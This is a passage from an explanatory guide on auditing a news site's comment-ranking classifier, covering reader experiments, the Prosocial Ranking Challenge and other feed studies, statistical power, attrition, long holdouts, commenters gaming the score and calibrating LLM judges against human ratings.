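Each reader should stay in one group throughout the experiment. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X that moved some people from a chronological feed to the platform's ranked feed, and others the opposite way. Switching to the ranked feed shifted people's opinions in a conservative direction, but switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. This is partly because people with the ranked feed started following conservative activists and kept following them after they switched back. So if a news site gave each reader the new ranking for a month and then the old one, the first month would still affect the results of the second.

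The auditor should also register the main outcomes in advance. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Showing readers January or June comments for a month

Most reader experiments use live content, which makes them realistic. But like an ordinary A/B test, they can't show whether producers have improved, because both groups read content from the same producers.

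One proposal for isolating the effect of production is for the auditor to extend the Mill Street comparison of January and June comments from one sitting to a month.

Suppose 40 local disputes drew comments in both January and June. A reporter writes a short, neutral briefing on each dispute, which all the readers see. Below it, half of the readers see the new ranking's top three comments from January, and the other half see its top three from June. They read about two disputes every weekday for four weeks. As before, the auditor measures how accurate the readers' beliefs are and whether they expect respect from commenters, at the start, at the end and a month later.

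The auditor should leave out disputes in which the facts changed between the two months, since a comment about bus times could be right in January and wrong in June. It is also better to wait until the following winter to show readers the comments, because in June they would recognise that week's news in the June comments and the January ones would seem stale.

A third group could see the January comments that the old newest-first rule would have shown. Suppose the average quiz scores are 50 with the old rule and January comments, 53 with the new rule and January comments, and 54 with the new rule and June comments. Then better selection raised scores by 3 points, and better writing raised them by 1 more.

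Adding readers won't make up for having too few disputes. The June comments might help a lot on Mill Street and not at all on school meals. If the true effect varies between disputes by 0.2 standard deviations, an estimate of the average effect from 40 disputes has a standard error of at least 0.2/√40, or about 0.03, however many readers take part. That is small enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations but not one of 0.03.

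This experiment can show that the June comments are better for readers, but not that the ranking made them better. A publisher that had introduced the ranking at five of its ten papers, chosen at random, could test the ranking's effect by comparing June comments from those five with June comments from the five that did not yet have it. In both versions readers only read the comments, so neither experiment measures how taking part in the discussion would help or harm them.

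### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five rankings on the live feeds of 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. It ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned each person either to the platforms' ordinary rankings or to one of these:

- *Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by Jigsaw's scores for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
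- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but subtracted points for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts with posts that cut against party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
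- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

The first two rankings were also supposed to reward nuance. Stray and colleagues dropped that score because it mostly reflected comment length, much as Kobayashi's team found with constructiveness.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's. The index combined ratings of each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees with questions about how comfortable people were having friends on each side. The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. SD stands for standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

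| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
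| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Polarisation fell slightly. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the rankings reversed about two and a half years of growth. But the fall was less than 4% of the average gap, which was 40 degrees. The thermometer result, unlike the index as a whole, is significant only at the 10% level.

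People reported slightly worse experiences when asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learnt something useful, been affected negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. Add News had the largest estimated fall in polarisation and the largest fall in reported experience, so an auditor who measured only polarisation could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who measured only experience.

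The evidence for worse experiences is stronger than the evidence for less polarisation. The published standard errors give p-values of about 0.002 for experiences and 0.02 for polarisation. The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had said in *Dependent Variables*, their list of planned outcomes, that they would correct for testing several main outcomes. The results table has eight survey outcomes, so a strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, and only the change in experiences would pass.

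Time on Facebook fell by about 7% of its average, time on Reddit fell by about 11%, and time on X rose by about 11%. These changes were fairly large relative to how little people used each site. But the pooled figures for time are almost identical to the combined figures for the two Jigsaw rankings alone. The simple average of the five separate estimates for X is only about +0.13 minutes, partly because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. It would therefore be too broad to conclude that better rankings increase time on X.

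The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The news quiz showed people five recent headlines, some altered to make them false. The pooled effect on quiz scores was −0.024 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to +0.07, so a large gain is unlikely. Even Add News produced no significant improvement. But a five-headline quiz is a crude measure, and people could have learnt plenty that the quiz didn't cover.

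The effect may also differ by party, which the average does not show. News knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who weren't Democrats and rose slightly, but not significantly, among Democrats. This was one of 24 subgroup comparisons on the survey outcomes, so it needs to be replicated, but it is a good reason for a news site to check results separately for its own groups of readers.

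None of this shows how producers would respond, because too few of their readers had the new rankings. The experiment was like applying new rules to the January comments in the news site example. The organisers expect the effect to grow when producers have better incentives, but this is untested, and some producers might turn to mimicry instead. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, they also expect a larger effect from reaching people's phones and from less polarised people sharing less polarising posts.

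### Why X moved and Facebook didn't

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a more direct change on 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. After three days without changes, a browser extension pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, the extension added more hostile posts to another group's feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

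The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. In answers to questions placed in the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second reported more, but those differences had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the change in warmth lasted.

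This 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar, but it is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, and it came partly from people feeling cooler towards their own.

The Meta experiments found nothing comparable. For three months, Nyhan and colleagues reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation, changed significantly. According to Stray and colleagues, experiments in the same project that removed reshared posts, removed political adverts or showed posts in date order also had no effect on polarisation.

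Low precision doesn't obviously explain the difference in results. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that they could detect an effect on polarisation of 0.019 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.027 found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But they say they can confidently rule out only effects beyond 0.12 on all eight measures, so their results don't contradict the Challenge's finding outright.

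The difference may lie in what the rankings changed. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts because of who had written them, and uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues, who recruited only people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics, demoted posts for their content, and people saw 91% fewer hostile posts. A null result from changing the sources in a feed is therefore weak evidence about a ranking that promotes constructive comments. Timing could also matter, since Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings after one week, while Nyhan and colleagues surveyed people weeks or months into their experiment.

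The Meta studies have the same gap on the producers' side. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the study of date-ordered feeds could not capture how a ranking changes what users produce.

### How many readers a small effect takes

By the formula for the rating panel, a simple comparison needs 15.68/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had planned for an effect of 0.1, which requires about 1,570 people per group, and Stray and colleagues aimed for about 1,500. For the 0.027 they found, the formula gives

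15.68 / 0.027² ≈ 21,500 people per group.

Asking the same questions before the experiment reduces this number, because the auditor can then remove the differences that already existed between people. If answers before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the number by 1 − r²:

| Correlation between answers before and after | People needed per group |
|---|---|
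| No baseline survey | 21,500 |
| 0.5 | 16,100 |
| 0.7 | 11,000 |
| 0.9 | 4,100 |

Feelings about political parties are very stable, so a baseline survey makes an experiment's estimates much more precise. About 5,000 people in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge answered a later survey. Comparing only their later answers would have given a standard error of about 0.03, but with baseline answers and repeated surveys the reported standard error was 0.012. Reaching that precision only by recruiting more people would have taken nearly seven times as many.

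A baseline quiz would help a news site less if it covered disputes its readers had never heard of, since most readers would be guessing. A general test of local knowledge or reading comprehension might predict their later scores better.

Pooling the rankings also makes the estimates more precise. Comparing one ranking's 1,400 or so people with the 2,729 in the control group gave standard errors of about 0.018 for polarisation. Comparing all five rankings with the control group reduced this to 0.012, which is like doubling the size of both groups. But the pooled result is an average of five different rankings, so it could have been zero if two had reduced polarisation and three had increased it.

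Even so, the experiment was a little small. If the true pooled effect is 0.027, an experiment this precise would detect it only about 60% of the time. For a single ranking, an estimate had to exceed about 0.035 to be significant, so the two significant estimates, 0.042 and 0.044, are probably too high. Stray and colleagues also say that the two Jigsaw rankings were not statistically distinguishable, so the table can't show that subtracting points for toxicity is worthwhile.

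A pilot can make an experiment look more powerful than it is. From a pilot with 70 people, Piccardi and colleagues calculated a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the confidence interval for the final survey ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. That implies a standard error of about 1 degree, which gives only about a 50% chance of detecting a 2-degree effect.

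### Losing people along the way

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. About 17,100 installed the extension, but many soon removed it. 9,386 people kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 53% of them answered at least one of the two later surveys. Only 3,739 people completed the last one, although Stray and colleagues had hoped for up to 12,000.

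They suspect that confusion about payment was partly to blame. People were due $5 for each of two surveys months later, and many wrote to ask where their money was. By contrast, 83% of eligible participants in Nyhan and colleagues' study completed at least one survey after the election. Those participants joined through an invitation at the top of their Facebook feed and had nothing to install.

Losing readers makes an experiment less precise, but losing different kinds of readers from each group is worse because it can bias the comparison. Suppose that if everyone stayed, readers of the January comments and readers of the June comments would both rate how respected they feel at an average of 5 out of 10. If all the January readers stay but the 20 unhappiest of every 100 June readers leave, and those 20 would have averaged 2, the remaining 80 average (500 − 40)/80 = 5.75. The June comments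 then seem to have made readers feel more respected, even though they drove some readers away.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows little sign of this problem. The treated and control groups answered later surveys at rates that differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Dropping people who removed the extension within a week didn't bias the comparison either, because nobody's ranking changed during their first two weeks. Similar response rates don't rule the problem out, though, since contented people could have left one group while annoyed people left the other.

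Recruitment is also the main expense. The organisers had expected to spend about $50,000 per ranking to recruit and pay participants. They spent more than $400,000 in total, or over $80,000 per ranking, and more than four-fifths of that went on finding people rather than paying them for surveys. A news site can invite its own readers for much less, though the most loyal ones will probably be the most likely to accept.

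Delays also shortened the experiment. The two Jigsaw rankings started on 6 September, but the other three started a month later on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. By the final survey in January, people had spent about four months with the first two rankings and about three with the others, rather than the full six.

### When the first month gives the wrong answer

Companies can usually rely on short experiments. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement at the workshop that an effect rarely switches between positive and negative as an experiment goes on. They cite a review of 200 Netflix experiments in which the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same decision 95% of the time.

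But the participants named three kinds of change for which reversals are more common: pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from games, and changes to content quality or relevance. A quality ranking belongs to the third group, and the best-known reversals do too:

- Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that demote things like clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years, they were less active than other users.
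- YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.
- Bing deliberately made some people's search results worse. They put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, which could pass for greater engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

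There are few details about the first two. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, an earlier workshop paper by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), cites an internal document for Facebook's one-month result, but books for Facebook's two-year result and YouTube's figures. It doesn't give the size of the two-year fall.

A reversal like Facebook's needs only a quick benefit and a slow cost. Suppose a news site stops demoting clickbait. Visits rise by 2% at once, but disappointed readers gradually drift away, which eventually costs 5%, with half of that loss arriving in the first six months. After t months, the percentage change in visits is

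2 − 5 × (1 − 2^(−t/6)).

| Time since the change | Effect on visits |
|---|---|
| 1 month | +1.5% |
| 3 months | +0.5% |
| 6 months | −0.5% |
| 2 years | −2.7% |

The effect turns negative after about four and a half months. A site that tested this for three months would have kept the clickbait, and comparing results at two weeks and two months would have reinforced that mistake.

That makes the Netflix evidence a little less reassuring. Long experiments are also an unusual sample, because teams tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large and reserve long ones for their most important changes. But the workshop's participants thought that published work exaggerates how often reversals happen, because reversals make interesting stories. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that systematic evidence is scarce and that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

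The news site could keep a random 5% of its readers on the old ranking for at least a year, and survey both them and a sample of the other readers after one, three, six and twelve months. It should commit to the full period beforehand, since a disappointing first month will tempt managers to stop. If it retrains the classifier during the experiment, it should record when, because the experiment will then measure the effect of a series of rankings rather than the one it launched.

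### What returning readers can't prove

Facebook, YouTube and Bing were measuring how much people used their services. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as the active choice to use a platform, which companies measure through figures such as daily users. They report that quality signals often increase retention in the long run. That gives businesses a reason to care about quality, but high retention doesn't prove that the content is good. People may return to a comment section because they learn from it, because they are still arguing with someone, or because no other site covers their town.

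Usage also responds to ranking much more readily than attitudes do. In the 2020 Meta experiments, a largely chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about 20% and on Instagram by about 10%, without any measurable effect on polarisation. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes seldom affect attitudes enough for a typical experiment to detect, but find that they can change how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment. A news site with a limited budget should therefore measure outcomes the comments could directly affect, such as what readers know about Mill Street and whether they expect a hostile reply, before their opinion of society.

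A long holdout also doesn't show how producers would behave under a different ranking. During Facebook's two-year holdout, publishers were writing for the main feed, which demoted clickbait. If Facebook had removed the quality terms for everyone, publishers would have had more reason to produce clickbait, and activity might have fallen further or sooner.

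## Combining the measures into a verdict

The auditor now has a rise in the classifier's score, a change in the panel's ratings and the results of the reader experiments, all on different scales. To compare them, the auditor has to estimate how much the panel's ratings would have risen if the whole rise in the score reflected better content.

### A worked audit of the news site

The numbers in this audit are invented, and they replace those in earlier examples where the two differ. The panel rates 1,250 comments from January and 1,250 from June in one mixed batch. People wrote the January comments before they adapted to the ranking. For those comments, the standard deviation is 24 points for the classifier's scores and 20 points for the panel's ratings. A January comment with a classifier score one standard deviation higher gets a panel rating 0.6 standard deviations higher, on average.

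By June the average score has risen by 12 points, or 0.50 standard deviations. If the June comments follow the same pattern as the January ones, then

predicted gain with the panel = 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 standard deviations.

The panel finds a gain of 0.06, with a standard error of 0.04, which is 20% of the predicted 0.30. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.02 to 0.14, or about −6% to 46% of the prediction. The audit gap is the predicted gain minus the panel's, 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24.

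Comparing 0.06 with 0.50 without using the prediction would exaggerate the problem, because the classifier and the panel only partly agreed even before anyone adapted. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, make the same point about schools, where even meaningful gains on one test don't fully carry over to another.

The auditor also runs the reader experiments. Before seeing any results, the auditor wrote down a threshold for each measure:

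| Measure | Threshold | Result (95% interval) | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the predicted gain that the panel finds | 50% | 20% (−6% to 46%) | Below |
| Discernment, in points | +3 | +1 (−3 to +5) | Cannot tell |
| Expected respect, from 1 to 4 | +0.10 | +0.30 (0.14 to 0.46) | Above |
| Expected respect, with courtesies deleted from both months | +0.10 | +0.04 (−0.12 to 0.20) | Cannot tell |

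A result counts as above or below the threshold only if the whole interval is on that side. Deleting the courtesies cuts the gain in expected respect by 0.26, with a standard error of about 0.11, so they probably account for at least some of it. The verdict might read:

Less than half of the predicted improvement, and possibly none of it, appeared in the panel's ratings. Readers of the June comments expect more respect, at least partly because of courtesy phrases. The audit cannot establish whether these readers are better at telling true statements from false ones.

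### The same test for AI systems

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use much the same benchmark to compare AI systems. They start with a cheap score from a language-model judge and a more expensive measure of quality. On a small sample they learn how the score predicts the expensive measure, and then they test whether the prediction still holds for each new system or period. For the news site, the test would use

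residual = panel's rating − rating predicted from the classifier's score.

If the June residuals average zero, the score is still a fair guide to average quality. In the example they average 1.2 − 6 = −4.8 panel points, which is the audit gap of 0.24 in different units.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which five set-ups of Llama models answered. A stronger language model, rather than people, supplied the expensive measure. The prediction they had learnt from one set-up held for three others. It failed for the fifth, which they had told to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the test fails, they advise relearning the prediction or not reporting a level of quality.

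They recommend 50 to 200 expensive labels for each test. The news site's residuals have a standard deviation of about 16 panel points, so 200 June comments would give a standard error of 16/√200, or about 1.1, which is easily small enough to detect a gap of 4.8 points. But the interval for the share of the gain that is real would run from about −17% to 57%, so the auditor couldn't yet say that less than half of the gain was real.

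An average residual of zero can also hide errors that cancel out. The classifier might overrate polite comments and underrate blunt ones by the same amount. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the scores.

### When the prediction itself is wrong

The 0.6 describes differences between comments, mostly by different people, so it may not equal the effect of improving one comment. People who know a lot about traffic may cite more sources and also argue better, but someone who learns to cite a source doesn't gain that knowledge. A real improvement could therefore fall well short of the prediction.

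Companies have the same difficulty when they use early behaviour to predict later behaviour. Sigerson and colleagues point out that people with more free time use a platform more both now and later, so the correlation exaggerates what the company would gain by increasing use now. They cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the radio service Pandora, where methods relying on such correlations often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

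The auditor can check the 0.6 using the comments that an editor altered to test the panel. Adding a real reason to those comments raised their scores by 15 points with the classifier and 10 with the panel, or 0.8 panel standard deviations per classifier standard deviation. Adding courtesy phrases raised the scores by 15 and 2 points, a ratio of 0.16. A rise of 0.50 in the classifier score should have brought a panel gain of 0.40 if people had added only reasons, and 0.08 if they had added only courtesies. The panel found a gain of 0.06, which supports the verdict. If the ratio for reasons had been 0.3, the predicted gain would have been 0.15, the interval for the share would have run from −12% to 92%, and the auditor would have had to answer "cannot tell".

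A publisher with many papers could also compare each paper's gain on the score with its gain on the panel. But if one paper's sample includes several excellent comments by chance, both of its gains will look larger, so the two will seem related even if nothing has changed. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to fix this by splitting each sample at random and measuring one gain in each half, so that the two gains don't share the same chance errors.

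Noise in the ratings is less of a threat. The auditor measures both the 0.6 and the panel's gain in standard deviations of the panel's ratings, so noise shrinks them in the same proportion. The share stays the same on average, but its interval gets wider. More comments or more raters would narrow it.

The 0.6 is also an estimate. With 1,250 January comments, its standard error is about 0.02, which hardly matters here. With 50, it would be about 0.09, and the predicted gain could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.39. When Landesberg and Narayan ignored this kind of uncertainty, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. This rose to about 95% when they refitted the prediction in each of 2,000 random resamples and corrected its bias. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) go further with a model of state test and NAEP trends that estimates how reliable each trend is, how closely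 the true trends match, and how biased the state trends are as estimates of the NAEP ones.

Comments becoming more alike can also look like mimicry, even when nobody has gamed the classifier. Suppose the standard deviation of the classifier's scores falls from 24 in January to 12 in June, while each extra point still goes with half a point from the panel. The correlation between score and rating then drops from 0.6 to 0.35, which an auditor could mistake for a sign of mimicry. To avoid this mistake, the auditor can compare how many panel points go with each classifier point in the two months. An auditor who divides the 12-point rise by June's standard deviation will also get 1.0 instead of 0.50, and so will expect twice the gain. Using January's standard deviations throughout avoids this.

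The other is a change in the mix of topics. Suppose the classifier gives comments on planning an average score of 66 and comments on sport an average of 42, while the panel gives both an average of 50. If planning grows from half of the comments to three-quarters, the classifier's average rises by 6 points and the panel's stays the same. The auditor guards against this by sampling equal numbers of comments from each kind of article, but must then calculate the rise in the classifier's score from those same comments, not from the site's dashboard.

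If a language model does most of the rating, its bias can hide a real gain as well as produce a false one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a feature makes writing plainer and shorter, but the judge rates long answers higher, so its scores show no measurable effect. Blind human labels for 15 random outputs from each version are enough to correct the bias and show that the feature helps.

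The human sample also limits the precision. For yes-or-no judgements, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected average as the sum of two parts. One shrinks as the model rates more comments, and the other shrinks as people rate more. Suppose a model judges 10,000 comments and labels 60% of them yes, people check 200 of them, the model is wrong on a fifth, and the true share of yes is 50%. The standard error is then about 3 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the 200 human checks, so having the model judge a million more comments would make almost no difference.

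### Setting thresholds before the results arrive

A threshold of half the predicted gain is a judgement, and a site could reasonably choose another. If it plans to punish commenters for mimicry, it should require stronger evidence than if it only plans to adjust the classifier. Either way, it should check what its audit can detect. With a standard error of 0.04 on a prediction of 0.30, the measured share of the predicted gain has a standard error of 13 percentage points. The audit then has an 80% chance of placing the share on the correct side of half only if the true share is at least 87% or at most 13%. For true shares between those values, "cannot tell" will be a common result. Auditing four times as many comments would narrow that range to 31–69%.

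A verdict of "cannot tell" should come with the interval and the size of experiment needed to find out. The discernment result in the example is what an experiment with about 450 readers per group might give. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain would take about 1,570 per group. If the site won't fund an experiment that large, neither it nor its critics can say whether readers learnt anything.

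With several outcomes, the auditor has to decide how they combine. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify uses for launching a change:

- at least one success metric improves significantly;
- tests show that no guardrail metric has fallen by more than a margin set in advance;
- no metric gets significantly worse;
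- the experiment passes its validity checks, for instance that the groups have the intended sizes.

The news site could use the panel's rating and discernment as success metrics. As a guardrail, it might require that the share of new commenters who get hostile replies rise by no more than 2 percentage points. As a validity check, it could confirm that raters can't guess which month a comment came from.

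The right statistical correction depends on whether the verdict requires just one test to pass or all of them. Two success metrics give the site two chances to pass by luck, so it should test each at the 2.5% level instead of 5%. Guardrails don't need this correction, because they all have to pass, but each one adds another chance for a harmless change to fail. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that a harmless change will pass ten independent guardrails, each with 80% power, only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Leaving aside the last two conditions, the site needs 95% power on each test to keep 80% power for a decision with three guardrails, which takes about two-thirds more data.

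For managers who prefer a single number, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows how to average a sensitive proxy, such as clicks, with a noisier but more important outcome, such as plays. The proxy should get more weight when true effects on it closely track those on the outcome, and less as the experiment grows and the outcome becomes easier to measure. In data from 15 Netflix tests, the best blend was 52% clicks and 48% plays with 5 million people per group, but about 90% plays with 25 million. In simulations, relying on the proxy alone produced more false positives as experiments grew, because larger samples make small effects on the proxy detectable even when the outcome hasn't changed.

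Chou's weights come from how the two measures moved together in past experiments, and producers who target the proxy can break that link. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60, then starts sending notifications every 7 days. Commenters have been targeting the classifier's score, so it should get no weight in the verdict. Averaging the panel's rating with expected respect would also be a mistake, because the courtesies could offset the missing reasons.

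### When the measures disagree

The measures will often disagree, and each pattern has more than one explanation.

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's ratings rise but reader outcomes don't | Readers skip the longer comments or already know the reasons; the quiz is too crude; the comments have fooled the panel | Record which comments people read, quiz them on those, and have a reporter check a random set of claims |
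| Reader outcomes rise but the panel's ratings don't | Readers respond to courtesies; the panel's questions miss a real improvement, such as clearer writing | Delete the courtesies; ask readers what helped, and have the panel rate that quality in both months |
| Only retired measures show gains | Commenters learnt those questions, or they improved at something the new questions don't cover | Ask a fresh question about the same quality in a different form |
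| Only large producers show gains | They have staff to study the ranking, or staff to check facts; the samples from small producers are too small | Calculate the predicted gain for each group, and check claims from both |

The worked audit mostly fits the second pattern, and deleting the courtesies was the right next test.

Large producers can show the biggest gain and also the most mimicry. Suppose campaign groups' scores rise by 1.0 standard deviation and their panel ratings by 0.10, while private individuals' scores rise by 0.10 and their ratings by 0.05. The campaign groups improved twice as much, but achieved only 17% of their predicted gain, compared with 83% for the individuals. An auditor who doesn't know which groups to compare can first measure the gap for each producer, as Koretz and Béguin suggest doing for schools, and then see what the producers with the largest and smallest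 gaps have in common. Any explanations this suggests still need testing, since some producers will have unusually large or small gaps by chance.

### Repairing the score or keeping it

The ranking may still be worth keeping after a verdict of mimicry. Koretz and Béguin accept that an accountability system can do a lot of good overall despite its distortions. Suppose that in January the panel gave the new ranking's top three comments an average score of 52, compared with 40 for newest-first, and that in June the averages are 50 and 41. The ranking's advantage has shrunk from 12 points to 9, but readers would still be worse off with newest-first.

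The site should, however, stop using the average score as evidence that comments are improving. A score that doesn't reliably show improvement can still rank comments sensibly. For example, Landesberg and Narayan's judge greatly overestimated the unhelpful system but still ranked it last.

The site can also repair the score. If courtesy phrases account for most of the gap, it could remove them from the text before the classifier reads it, or train the classifier on pairs of comments that differ only in their courtesies and carry the same label. If one feature, such as a bonus for length, causes most of the problem and adds little accuracy, dropping it is simpler. Both kinds of repair can do harm. Courtesies may have made some readers feel more welcome, so the site should keep expected respect as a guardrail. Commenters will also adapt to the repaired score, so the auditor will need to take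 a new baseline before they do.

### Why the panel's ratings must stay out of training

The panel's ratings are more careful than the original labels, but using them to retrain the score can make the panel a less reliable check on whether content improved. Suppose a site does this, and an increase of one standard deviation in the new score goes with an increase of 0.8 in the panel's rating, compared with 0.6 before. Six months later, the score has risen by 0.50 standard deviations and the panel's rating by 0.38, which is 95% of the predicted 0.40. But a second panel, which asks different questions, finds a gain of only 0.05.

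The first panel's result was no longer independent evidence, because commenters had learnt from the ranking what those raters liked, including whatever fooled them. Keeping some of the rated comments out of the training data wouldn't have helped, because their ratings would still reflect the same raters' preferences.

So the site has to choose one use for each set of ratings, and should train the classifier only on ratings for retired questions. The repair should also use new pairs of comments, not the ones the editor wrote to test the panel.

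### Who should hold the audit data

The people who train the classifier will want the best data available, and their managers will want good results, so a rule against sharing is safer if neither group has the data. An outside auditor, such as a university team, could hold the questions, the individual ratings and a copy of the January comments. The site would receive averages and intervals, and would have to give the auditor a dated list of changes to the classifier and every comment with its score.

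The auditor should draw the sample, because a site could choose to submit only good comments. Even with honest selection, results can remain biased if the auditor checks items selectively and then treats them as an ordinary sample, as *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows. If people rate every comment that scores above 70 but only one in ten of the rest, each rated comment from the rest has to count ten times in the average. The auditor can also save public pages on random days and check that those comments appear in the site's data.

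The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to relevant data. The auditors' fees can't depend on the result. These audits check whether a platform complies with the act, which doesn't require platforms to show that their content has improved.

A news site would have to put similar terms in a contract. The contract should fix the fee in advance, let the auditor publish the verdict whatever it is, and prevent the site from ending the arrangement after the data is collected but before the auditor reports.
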